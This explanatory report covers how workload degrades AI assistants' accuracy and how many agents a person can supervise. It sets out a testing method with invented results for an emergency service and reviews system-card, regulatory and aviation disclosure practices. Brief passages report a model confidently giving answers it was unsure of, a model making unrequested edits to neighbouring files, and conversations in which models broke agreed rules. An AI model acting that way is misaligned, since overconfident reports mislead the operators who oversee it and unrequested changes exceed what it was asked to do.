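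Both pieces are commentary and don't measure how people perform. It remains unclear how many agents one person can supervise before serious errors get through. In the fan-out formula, the number depends on how long an agent works on its own and how long its output takes to check. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its output takes five minutes to check, one person can keep 20 / 5 + 1 = 5 agents busy. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the number falls to two. Someone told to run five agents anyway has to check less carefully or leave agents waiting.

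Better agents raise fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, only if their work becomes quicker to check relative to the time it took, for example because a program can test most of it. An agent that works alone for twice as long may also produce twice as much to review, and then the ratio of working time to review time stays the same.

A similar calculation applies to people who review a stream of separate answers. Suppose a reviewer receives 480 answers in an eight-hour day and a full check takes three minutes. The reviewer can check 160 of them, or a third. If 2% of the answers are wrong, there are about ten errors, and a reviewer who checks a random third would find only about three, even by catching every error in the answers checked. If the number of answers doubles, the reviewer can check only a sixth. If higher load also makes the AI less accurate, the number of missed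 errors rises for both reasons.

Bainbridge gives a reason to doubt that the reviewer could instead rely on skimming all 480. When a computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't check whether each decision is right and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. Silent failures usually look acceptable. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

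### From roads to control rooms and offices

The times measured in cars don't apply to other work. A driver at 120 km/h has to act within seconds, but the scene is familiar and a few glances show most of what matters. A document reviewer can often wait an hour before acting, but may need that hour to understand the document. Other work probably does resemble driving in that people can take control before they understand the situation. An operator who clicks "accept" on a handover may not yet understand it, just like a driver whose hands have just reached the wheel.

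The arithmetic of queues applies to any team that answers requests, but the fan-out experiments assumed that the machines were alike and independent. An office worker may supervise one agent that writes code and another that drafts a contract, and has to recall a different set of facts when switching between them. Olsen and Wood list this switching as one part of interaction time, but Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure it separately. Fan-out is therefore probably lower for a mixed group of agents than for identical ones with the same average times.

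Control rooms are closest to the plants Bainbridge wrote about, and the paper's advice for them depends on how fast a failure develops. If the process can safely stop, it should stop automatically. If it has to keep running and the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, a person can take over. If the failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says that nobody should build the process.

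## How to measure a load limit

Deployers can't plan for takeovers without knowing the load at which their system stops being reliable. Published scores seldom give that figure for a deployer's own work, but a fairly small test can. The emergency service whose assistant sorts reports by urgency could run one like this:

1. **Choose the unit of load.** It should be something operators can count during a shift, such as reports per prompt.
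2. **Fix the tasks and the target.** The service collects a set of reports with known correct answers. It decides before the test what success rate it needs and what counts as a failure.
3. **Confirm that the assistant can sort each report alone.** Reports it can't sort alone tell the service about difficulty, not load.
4. **Raise only the load.** The instructions, model version and settings stay the same while the number of reports per prompt goes up.
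5. **Repeat at each level** with many different groups of reports.
6. **Score single reports and complete lists.** A list counts as right only if every report in it is right.
7. **Compare the results with the independent-errors baseline**, to see whether load makes each report more likely to fail.
8. **Fit a curve** and find where it crosses the target.

### Checking that a task is solved alone

One correct answer is weak evidence that a system can do a task reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions.

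Accumulated errors alone can cause a drop of about this size. Four answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) if their errors are unrelated. The exam gives models one question at a time, so it doesn't measure load. Its questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy ones, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it.

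Requiring three correct answers out of three, as Li and colleagues did, still admits some unreliable tasks. A report that the assistant sorts correctly 90% of the time will meet that standard 73% of the time (0.9³). The service should therefore measure the success rate for single reports with fresh attempts rather than assume it is 100%.

The test reports should also resemble the ones the service actually receives. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, so a service that receives photographs should test photographs and text separately.

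### Running the test

The service should draw each group of reports at random and shuffle their order, so that one unusually hard combination doesn't skew the result. Chen and colleagues reran part of their experiment with the items in two new orders and got much the same load curve, but order may matter more in other tasks.

Adding reports also makes the prompt longer. To find out whether the number of reports or the length of the prompt causes the failures, the service can test a few prompts that contain five reports and enough irrelevant text to match the length of a prompt with 40 reports.

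Lowering a model's temperature makes its choice of words less random, which can make test results steadier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour testers are trying to measure.

New prompts usually add more information than repeats of old ones. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

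Unreadable and incomplete answers should count as failures, because the operator can't use them. Chen and colleagues counted them but first allowed up to three retries. A deployer whose software doesn't retry should expect a lower success rate. When their experiment also required models to give an answer for every item, nearly 30% of the outputs for 2,000 items were unreadable. Kutomanov counts every replacement as wrong from the point where the model loses its place in the text, so a broken answer can't raise the score.

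### A worked example

Suppose the service has 500 reports that the assistant can sort alone. In ten fresh attempts at each, it makes ten errors in 5,000, a success rate of 99.8%. The service then sends 200 prompts at each of five loads. It wants at least 90% of the lists to be completely right. These are the invented results:

| Reports per prompt | Single reports right | Complete lists right | Independent-errors baseline for lists |
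|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.5% (197 of 200) | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.55% | 96% (192) | 98.0% |
| 20 | 99.25% | 89% (178) | 96.1% |
| 40 | 98.6% | 71% (142) | 92.3% |
| 80 | 97.0% | 41% (82) | 85.2% |

With 20 reports, the assistant gets 0.75% of them wrong, almost four times its error rate on single reports, so load is clearly causing errors at that level. With five or ten reports, it also does worse than on single reports, but the difference is too small to be sure that load is the cause.

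To find the limit, the service fits a logistic curve, a standard choice for results that are either right or wrong. It describes the odds, which are the share of lists that are right divided by the share that are wrong. If *p* is the share that are right and *n* is the number of reports, the best fit is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.04 − 1.19 × log₂(*n* / 20)

Each doubling of the load therefore lowers the logarithm of the odds by 1.19. The curve is within one percentage point of all five measured results. At the 90% target, the odds are 9 to 1 and their logarithm is 2.20. Solving for *n* gives

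*n* = 20 × 2^((2.04 − 2.20) / 1.19) ≈ 18

The load limit is about 18 reports. The curve-fitting program gives a standard error of 0.14 for the curve at that point. Dividing by the slope converts this to 0.12 doublings of the load, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.23 doublings either way. The limit therefore lies between about 15.5 and 21.5 reports, and a cautious service would send no more than 15 at a time.

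If the error rate per report had stayed at 0.2%, the service could have sent 52 reports before the share of fully correct lists fell below 90%. The actual limit is about a third of that because load raises the error rate of each report.

If the model has a threshold curve, a smooth line through widely spaced points could put its limit in the wrong place. The service can check the estimate by testing a few more loads near it, such as 15 and 25 reports.

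### Why errors in one prompt are linked

At 40 reports per prompt, the service has 8,000 scored reports, but they aren't independent trials. If the assistant loses its place, it may get ten reports wrong in one prompt and none in the next. Treating the reports as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

For groups of equal size, the variance of the average increases by a factor of

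1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of reports in each prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two reports in the same prompt. Even a small correlation matters in large groups. If *ρ* is 0.05 and *m* is 40, the factor is 2.95, so the 8,000 reports carry as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. The margin around the 98.6% success rate grows from 0.26 percentage points to 0.44.

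Statisticians call the corrected figure a clustered standard error. The size of the correction depends on the test. In Miller's calculations for Anthropic models on three public tests with related questions, the clustered errors were 3.05 times the simple ones on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculation.

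Scoring complete lists avoids most of the problem, since each prompt then counts as one trial. But the worked example reuses the same 500 reports in many prompts, so a few difficult reports could affect many lists. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger than calculated.

### How many trials a strict target needs

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 / *n*, which is known as the rule of three.

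A single failure raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

These trials must be independent and run at the load in question. Six prompts of 50 reports count as six trials, not 300, because reports in the same prompt aren't independent. Sorting 300 lists of five reports perfectly is also weak evidence about lists of 20. To support a failure rate below 1% for lists of 20, the service needs to sort 300 of those lists perfectly, a total of 6,000 reports.

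If the service set a strict target of 99% of lists completely right, the curve fitted to the invented results would put the limit between four and five reports. That limit is below the lowest load tested, and the estimate rests on only three failed lists, so the service would need many more trials with small groups before relying on it.

The usual formula for a margin of error is also unreliable in small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 tasks right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. The rule of three allows a failure rate of up to about 15%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and shows intervals for a tool-use test with only 20 items.

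### When two kinds of load interact

Long reports may lower the number that the assistant can handle. To find out, the service can test every combination of a few lengths and a few group sizes. In this invented grid, the first column of results repeats the worked example:

| Reports per prompt | Lists right, reports of about 50 words | Lists right, reports of about 800 words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 96% |
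| 10 | 96% | 87% |
| 20 | 89% | 60% |

Changing one load at a time would have missed the worst result. Longer reports do little harm in groups of five, and groups of 20 nearly reach the target when the reports are short. If length and number each lowered the odds of a correct list by a fixed factor, regardless of the other, about 75% of the lists with 20 long reports would be right. Only 60% were, so each load makes the other more harmful. The limit is about 18 for short reports but below ten for long ones, so giving operators a single number would mislead them.

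Loads interact in real measurements. In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly when it had eight rules and the text contained only eight different words. With the same eight rules and 64 different words, it made nearly all of them correctly, even though the text was longer. The share of words that needed replacing mattered more than the number of rules. Longer text also reduced accuracy much more near the start of the answer than far into it.

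A full grid of three lengths and four group sizes, with 200 prompts for each combination, would take 2,400 prompts. If that is too many, a deployer can first run a small test of the extremes and then use most of the prompts on combinations near the target. If the work resembles the tasks in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the number of items mattered more than length, the deployer might test more group sizes than lengths.

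### Testing when the service is busy

Concurrency needs a different test from load within a prompt, because the load comes from other people's requests. A deployer that runs its own servers can raise the number of requests per minute step by step. A customer of a shared service can't control the total number of requests, but can send the same prompts at quiet and busy hours over several weeks. The GPT-4o time-of-day study used only one question, but the prompts should include many different ones.

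An answer that arrives too late to use should count as a failure. Suppose the service needs each list within 30 seconds, and the assistant sorts 190 of 200 lists correctly in both a quiet hour and a busy one. If every answer is on time in the quiet hour but 24 of the correct ones are late in the busy hour, the success rate falls from 95% to 83%. The service should record wrong and late answers separately, because smaller prompts may help with wrong answers and extra servers with late ones.

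A test program that waits for each answer before sending the next request slows down whenever the server does, so it may never overload the server. Evenly spaced test requests are also too gentle, because real requests sometimes arrive in bunches.

### What MLPerf measures

MLPerf Inference, a set of public tests run by the industry group MLCommons, includes server tests in which requests arrive at random times. A program sends them at a chosen average rate, without waiting for earlier answers. A system passes at that rate if enough of its answers meet a time limit, and its result is the highest rate at which it passes.

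Language models are tested against two time limits, one for the first token and one for the average time per later token. In the standard test with Llama 2 70B, an older open-weight model, these limits are 2 seconds and 0.2 seconds, and at least 99% of requests must meet them. A stricter version for interactive use lowers the limits to 0.45 seconds and 0.04 seconds.

MLPerf checks accuracy in a separate run over the whole set of test questions. The system must reach at least 99% of the score of a reference version of the model, or 99.9% in a stricter category. This prevents companies from making a system faster by greatly reducing its quality. MLPerf's audits also check outputs from the timed runs, to catch systems that behave differently when only speed is measured.

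MLPerf measures a load limit for speed and requires a minimum quality, but it doesn't publish a curve of accuracy against requests per second. Its results also come from systems that companies have prepared for the test, which uses a fixed set of questions. A deployer can use the same method and also measure accuracy under load by scoring every answer during the timed run and counting only those that are both correct and on time.

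### Retesting after a change

A load limit applies to one model version with one set of instructions and settings. An upgrade can lower the limit, as happened on long inputs between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A change to the prompt, the reasoning effort or the software around the model can also lower it.

Retests are cheaper when both versions receive the same prompts, because the service can then compare them prompt by prompt. If the two success rates have standard errors *SE*₁ and *SE*₂, and the results on the same prompts have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the difference is

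√(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² − 2*r* × *SE*₁ × *SE*₂)

If each version's estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 2.8 points when the versions receive different prompts. If they receive the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, it is 2 points. Without this pairing, the service would need twice as many prompts to get the same precision.

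The service chose the old reports because the old model could solve each one when it was given alone, but the new model may be unable to solve a few of them. Those reports would lower the new model's score at every load, which could be mistaken for a lower load limit. The service should therefore repeat the single-report test with the new model first and add some new reports.

A quick retest can concentrate on loads just below and just above the old limit. If the results there have changed, the service should measure the whole curve again, since its shape may have changed too.

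More detailed measurements can be expensive. Kutomanov's measurement of GPT-4o mini took 2,958 requests and would have cost about $6 at the normal price. Kutomanov estimates that the full procedure would cost up to about $9,500 at October 2026 prices for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which charge more per token and can write much longer answers. Repeat measurements should cost at most a tenth as much once the shape of the curves is known, but Kutomanov has not yet worked out how to choose which points to measure.

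### Whether test results predict real work

Kutomanov reviewed five kinds of test and found that the closer a test came to real use, the harder it was to measure load with it. For example, a program can check Kutomanov's word replacements exactly, but scoring responses to real instructions often takes judgment.

Testers can calibrate an artificial test against logged work. The service could take 100 real lists of about 20 reports from its records and have trained staff sort them again without seeing the assistant's answers. The artificial test predicted that the assistant would sort about 89% of such lists completely correctly. If the staff find that it did so for only 78 of the 100, the test overestimates the assistant's accuracy on this work, because chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The service should then lower its limit and look for what the test left out, such as reports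 that contradict each other.

Logged work has its own weakness, because busy hours may bring harder reports as well as more of them. A storm can produce many calls about the same flooded street, and the assistant may confuse them. In a simple comparison of busy and quiet hours, errors that partly come from the content of the reports would look like effects of their number. To separate the two, the service can resend old reports from quiet hours in larger groups, and reports from the storm one at a time. Using real reports avoids much of the objection to artificial tasks, although staff still have to establish the correct answers.

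Kutomanov also proposes connecting the two by adding a real prompt to the word-replacement test and measuring how much worse the model does on the replacements. If the prompt lowers accuracy as much as ten extra rules would, it has a weight of ten rules. This would let testers compare very different prompts without writing a special test for each. The method assumes that a real instruction uses up the same ability as a replacement rule, which Kutomanov hasn't yet tested. For now, a deployer will get a more trustworthy limit from its own logged tasks.

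## What system cards and regulations disclose about load

Few deployers will run hundreds of test prompts before using a model. Most will look for a load limit in what the developer has published, starting with the system card, which can exceed 200 pages for a leading model.

### Input length in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's system cards gave less detail about input length in September 2026 than in February. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported results at two input sizes, both for finding a passage and for reasoning over many passages. For Opus 4.8, it also reported separate results for inputs of 256,000 and one million tokens.

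By July, when Anthropic released Opus 5, the long-context section of the model's system card contained only one test, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its code. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 also has only this test. Anthropic gives one score, an average of 87.6% of hidden tests passed across 166 programs, and considers it a strong measure because the sessions ranged in length up to the full million tokens.

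ProgramBench is closer to a programmer's job than searching a conversation for the fourth poem is, but its average score can't show whether accuracy dropped in the longest sessions. The programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. Splitting the score by session length would help, but larger programs are probably also harder, so the split wouldn't isolate the effect of length.

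The time allowed matters too. Anthropic removed the test's usual six-hour limit, so a deployer with a deadline might get a lower score.

In the older card, half of the reasoning problems in the million-token category were too long for Anthropic's public service, so the company ran them with an internal setting. It gave a separate figure for the problems that did fit, and only that figure is limited to problems a customer could run.

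### Results for many requirements at once

None of the three cards has a heading for the number of instructions or tasks in a prompt, but the Fable 5.1 card's results for professional work include some relevant evidence.

The Legal Agent Benchmark gives an agent a file of documents and a short request like one a law partner might send to a junior colleague. Another model checks the result against a list of requirements written by experts. Each list has 23 to 194 requirements, with a median of 56. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the requirements on average but met all of them in 19.09% of the 1,235 tasks.

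If each requirement had a 90.81% chance of success and the errors were independent, the model would complete a task with 56 requirements about 0.5% of the time (0.9081⁵⁶). It would complete even the task with the shortest list only 11% of the time. The measured rate is higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some tasks. The results don't show whether longer lists make the model miss a larger share of the requirements. Anthropic could plot the success rate against list length using data it already has, although tasks with longer lists may also be harder.

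A deployer needs to know both the share of requirements met and the share of tasks completed, because neither predicts the other. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 on a separate set of 120 legal tasks at a different effort setting. There, the model met more of the requirements (93.3%) but completed fewer of the tasks (16.7%).

Anthropic doesn't always report both a partial-credit score and the share of tasks completed in full. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks on a computer desktop, it reports 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only tasks that satisfy every checkpoint count. For GDP.pdf, a test of questions about complex professional documents, it gives only the average share of requirements met, 85.4%. An insurer who needs every figure in a claim to be right can't tell from that average how many claims would be free of errors.

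### Server load, settings and uncertainty

Anthropic deliberately excludes server load when it measures the speed of agent teams. To compare one agent with a team of five, the company divides the tokens each agent reads and writes by fixed speeds, then adds the time the agent spends using tools and waiting for other agents. The comparison is fair because the result doesn't depend on batching, queues or hardware, but a deployer can't use it to predict how long the work will take when servers are busy.

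At the speeds Cloudflare gives for Kimi K2.6, an agent that has to write 100,000 tokens would need about 12 minutes with the server to itself and 34 minutes as one of 32 simultaneous users. Anthropic's method would give both the same latency.

Announcements of new models tend to give the best case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new models write up to 30% faster than their predecessors. An optional fast mode, at twice the price, is up to 2.5 times as fast. These figures are maximums, but an emergency service needs to know the slowest speed it should plan for.

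The settings in a system card may also differ from a deployer's. Anthropic's standard configuration for the Fable 5.1 results uses maximum reasoning effort and averages scores over five trials.

When Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request, an older Claude model can answer instead. In the team tests, this happened at least once in 72% of sessions but affected fewer than 1% of turns. The filters respond to the content of a request, not to demand, but a deployer who records only the name of the model it requested could misread the cause of an odd answer.

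The card reports uncertainty for some scores but not others. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so Fable 5.1's score of 52.6% has a 95% margin of roughly seven to nine points either way. Anthropic attributes most of this uncertainty to the choice of tasks, because on about two-thirds of them, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Other charts have 95% confidence intervals, but the main ProgramBench score has no margin.

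### Advice on limits and handover

The three cards' tables of contents have no heading for a recommended load limit or for handover. The Fable 5.1 card refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy for requirements on high-risk uses.

Anthropic includes practical advice when a test reveals something useful. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more tasks but also made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file, which the test counts as failures. Telling the model to be brief reduced these changes. Anthropic could warn operators about long lists of instructions in the same way.

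In testing Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An operator who waits for the model to express doubt before taking over may therefore wait too long.

Anthropic already has a way to study failures in ordinary use. Its Clio tool extracts aggregate statistics from real conversations while protecting users' privacy, and the company uses it to assess the model's apparent mood. Fable 5.1 and its twin Mythos 5.1 showed a negative mood in 1.5% of conversations on Anthropic's chat service, and about a sixth of those involved breaking agreed rules. These figures aren't failure rates, because a model can break a rule without showing distress. But Anthropic could use Clio to count broken rules, sort them by conversation length and publish something close to a load curve from live use.

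### Other developers' documents

OpenAI spreads the information over several documents. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra contains the scores on long inputs, while its safety documentation covers subjects such as alignment and monitoring. OpenAI reports there that it monitors all of Astra's outside work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes considerable computing power. This kind of monitor is meant to detect when a model acts against its instructions, and might not detect when a model has too many instructions to follow.

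Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives two scores on the eight-needle retrieval test, one averaged over inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and one for inputs of a million tokens. Accuracy at the full 128,000 tokens may be lower than the average.

The most detailed results by length come from Alibaba, an open-weight developer. Its 2025 card for a large Qwen3 model gives scores on the RULER tests at more than a dozen lengths, from 4,000 tokens to a million, with 260 test items at each length. These scores form a load curve, though only for artificial tasks. In its cards for the original Qwen3 models, Alibaba also recommends extending the input limit only for long texts, because the extension method can worsen results on short ones.

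Open-weight developers have reason to publish such advice because their customers run the models themselves and have to choose settings that a company like Anthropic chooses for its users.

| Document | Date | Results by input length | Other information about load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro card | November 2025 | Retrieval, two lengths | – |
| Alibaba, large Qwen3 card | 2025 | RULER tests, 4,000 to 1 million tokens | Number of test items at each length |
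| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card | February 2026 | Retrieval and reasoning, two lengths each | Effect of larger token budgets |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 card | July 2026 | One long-input test | Results for teams of agents |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | September 2026 | One long-input test, not split by length | Legal tasks scored by requirement and as a whole; speed without queues |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra announcement | 2026 | Retrieval, two lengths | Notes that carry over between context windows |

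These documents cover different generations of models, and some of the developers have newer cards. A dash means only that the table has no information there.

These gaps exist partly because system cards are mainly meant to help people judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's newest models and covers its chapters on biological threats, autonomy, cybersecurity, alignment and the model's own welfare, which serve that purpose. An operator deciding how many reports to put in a prompt needs information about ordinary reliability.

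### Rate limits, status pages and service agreements

Deployers get some information about load from other sources. Anthropic's developer guide warns that accuracy falls as inputs grow, but doesn't give figures for how much it falls or at what input length the decline starts.

Providers publish figures for their rate limits, which typically cap the number of requests and tokens a customer can send each minute. Anything above the cap is rejected with an error. The cap protects the provider's servers and divides their capacity among customers. It doesn't mark the point at which answers get worse, so a customer can stay far below it and still get worse answers by putting too many instructions in one prompt.

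A status page lists current and past faults and usually gives the share of time a service was available. It can report a loss of quality, as Anthropic's incident report did in 2025, but only once the provider has recognised the problem.

A service agreement is a contract, so it can give the customer a right to compensation. Providers commonly promise that the service will be available for a certain share of each month, and some also promise a certain speed. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a deployer has 20 busy hours a month and all 43 minutes fall within them, the service is down for about 3.6% of those hours.

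Agreements rarely promise that the answers will be right. A server that returns a list with one report missing still counts as working under an availability target. Providers have reason to avoid promises about quality, because they don't control what customers ask and the two sides might disagree about whether an answer was correct. A deployer could still negotiate a narrower promise, such as a minimum score on an agreed set of test prompts that it sends at busy and quiet hours.

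### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a developer to disclose a load limit. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that classify emergency calls or prioritize the dispatch of police, firefighters and ambulances. An assistant that sorts emergency reports by urgency would very likely be high-risk.

Three articles matter here:

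- **Article 13** requires instructions for use. They must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and the computing resources the system needs.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it performs unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
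- **Article 15** requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, which the instructions must declare. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings.

None of the three mentions load. The wording about known and foreseeable circumstances fits it best, because published experiments have made it foreseeable that a language model will make more errors when it has more to do. In the worked example of the emergency service, instructions that gave only the accuracy on single reports would leave out a circumstance that clearly affects it. This is an interpretation of the text that neither the courts nor the technical standards have settled.

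The other two articles would help less. Article 15 refers to "consistent" accuracy over the system's lifetime, which suggests a concern with gradual decline or faulty updates, though it could also mean the same accuracy in busy and quiet hours. Article 14 gives an operator the means to stop an overloaded system, but it doesn't specify how many operators there should be or how long they should have to understand the situation. A company could therefore install a stop button and still have too few people to do the work once someone presses it.

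These duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. If the emergency service buys a finished product, the seller has to write the instructions, and the service has to follow them and assign trained people to oversee the system. If the service builds its own assistant on a general-purpose model, it will usually be the provider and have to write the instructions itself, relying on what the model's developer has disclosed.

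The Act gives those developers separate, lighter duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. An annex also requires them to state the maximum input size, such as the context window. This is a technical maximum, and the Act does not specifically require developers to disclose a load limit.

The high-risk duties were postponed in 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, such as emergency dispatch, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, a deployer can use Articles 13 to 15 as a list of questions for its supplier, but can't use the Act to demand answers.

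### US state law and voluntary standards

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Developers covered by the law must publish a report with each new frontier model, listing the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. A load limit could count as such a condition, but the law doesn't require one. The law mainly addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An overloaded assistant that delays a few ambulances would cause far less harm than that.

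Anthropic cites this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as reasons for its compliance framework, which covers systemic risks. When the law deals mainly with catastrophes, companies will focus most of their testing on them.

Colorado's law on high-risk AI, which the legislature passed in 2024 and later postponed, came closer to the EU's approach. In its original form, the law required developers to tell deployers about foreseeable limitations and how a person should monitor the system. However, it mainly aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than errors that affect every group equally.

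Voluntary standards offer more useful language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document a system's limits, how people will oversee its output, and how far test results apply beyond the test conditions. ISO/IEC 25010, the international software quality standard, lists *capacity* as a characteristic, meaning how well a product's maximum limits meet its requirements. An engineer could use it to specify requests per minute and extend it to instructions per prompt. Neither standard sets a figure or requires anyone to publish one.

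### Aircraft manuals

Aviation regulators have required this kind of disclosure for decades. Each type of aircraft has a flight manual that lists its operating limits, such as weights and speeds, and US rules forbid pilots to exceed them. The Cessna 172S, a common light aircraft, has a maximum take-off weight of 2,550 pounds. A pilot can add up the weight of the passengers, bags and fuel before leaving the ground.

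Three features of these manuals would suit AI systems. First, the limits include a margin, whereas a language model's context window has none. An aircraft's structure must generally withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, so a pilot at the limit is still well short of the point of failure.

Second, manuals show how conditions combine. A table of take-off distances gives a figure for each combination of weight, temperature and altitude. Similarly, a deployer's grid would give different success rates for long and short reports.

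Finally, aircraft manuals distinguish a limit from the highest value tested. The Cessna's manual gives 15 knots as the strongest crosswind in which test pilots have demonstrated a landing, and states that this isn't a limitation. Stronger winds may or may not be safe. A developer who has tested a model with up to 50 instructions could likewise report 50 as the highest number tested rather than as a limit.

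A load limit for an AI system would have to name the task and the version. Pounds are a uniform measure of an aircraft's load, but one instruction can be much harder to follow than another. A provider can also update a model or the software around it overnight, whereas an aircraft stays the same between flights unless a mechanic changes it.

### Operational design domains

Automated vehicles are a closer comparison, because the conditions in which they work depend on software as well as physics. The engineering society SAE International includes weather, place, time of day and traffic characteristics in its definition of an operational design domain. A domain can therefore include traffic density, which is a measure of load.

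Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot shows how limiting a system to narrow conditions can help its operator. In 2023, California's DMV allowed the system on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. When it reached the edge of these conditions, it prompted the driver to take over within ten seconds. If the driver didn't respond, it stopped the car. The driver knew in advance when the system would work and roughly how long a handover could take. Judging by the simulator studies, ten seconds may still be too short for a distracted driver to understand the traffic.

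A domain normally describes what one vehicle can handle. In the San Francisco blackout, the fleet had too few support staff, so a domain that covered only roads, weather and speed would not have revealed the problem. To cover such an event, a domain would also need to state how many cars could request help at once before replies became too slow.

### How much companies should disclose

Companies applying for a permit to deploy driverless cars in California have to define a domain, and the public can see the approved areas. The dispute is over how much more they should disclose. In January 2026, Waymo argued for keeping the number of stopped cars secret because outsiders could work out from it how the company uses its fleet. That argument would apply equally to a detailed domain that included staff capacity.

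The objection has some merit. A competitor could learn from such figures where a company is short of staff or which streets its cars avoid. An attacker who knows how many simultaneous requests will overwhelm a service could try to send that many.

The case for disclosure is that other people bear some of the consequences when a company exceeds its limit. San Francisco's dispatchers and firefighters had to deal with Waymo's stopped cars without having known how large an outage the company could handle. They could have prepared with that information alone, without its trip records or staff schedules. In the invented example of 4,000 cars and 40 workers, it would have been enough to know that the staff could keep up with a blackout affecting 2,000 cars but not one affecting 3,000. A company that feared misuse could give the city this information in confidence, and a regulator could check it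 against the detailed records.

A developer of language models has less to lose by disclosing a load limit, because customers can measure one themselves and publish it, as Arize and Kutomanov did. A better argument for withholding the limit is that people would misread it. If the limit is 40 instructions for one kind of document, a deployer might trust the model with 40 much harder instructions. Aircraft manufacturers deal with that risk by printing the conditions beside the limit, and developers could do the same in a system card.

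## How to tell operators about a load limit and when to take over

A supplier might give an emergency service this warning about its AI assistant: "Performance may degrade under heavy load. Users should maintain appropriate oversight." The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't help an operator who has 45 cases open during a storm, with more coming in. The operator needs to know whether 45 cases is a heavy load for this assistant, what its mistakes look like, and what to do before those mistakes begin.

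### A statement an operator can use

Suppose the service uses a dispatch assistant that lists all open cases by urgency and rewrites the list whenever something changes. The service has tested 200 lists at each of four loads. It counted a list as right only if it contained every open case with the right urgency. The assistant got all 200 lists right with 20 open cases, 199 with 40, 194 with 60 and 173 with 80. From these invented results, the service could write:

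| Item | Statement for operators |
|---|---|
| Unit of load | Open cases, as counted by the call system |
| Limit | 60 open cases |
| Success rate at the limit | 97% of lists completely right (95% confidence interval: 94% to 99%) |
| Tested range | 20 to 80 open cases |
| Conditions | Typed reports of up to 50 words; the limit doesn't apply to longer ones |
| How it fails | A case is missing from the list or has the wrong urgency |
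| Warning signs | None in the list itself; compare its length with the call system's count |
| What to do | At 48 and rising, hold routine cases and have a second dispatcher take the 20 most urgent. At 60, stop relying on the list |
| Version and date | Assistant 3.2 with the instructions of November 2; tested November 9–13, 2026 |

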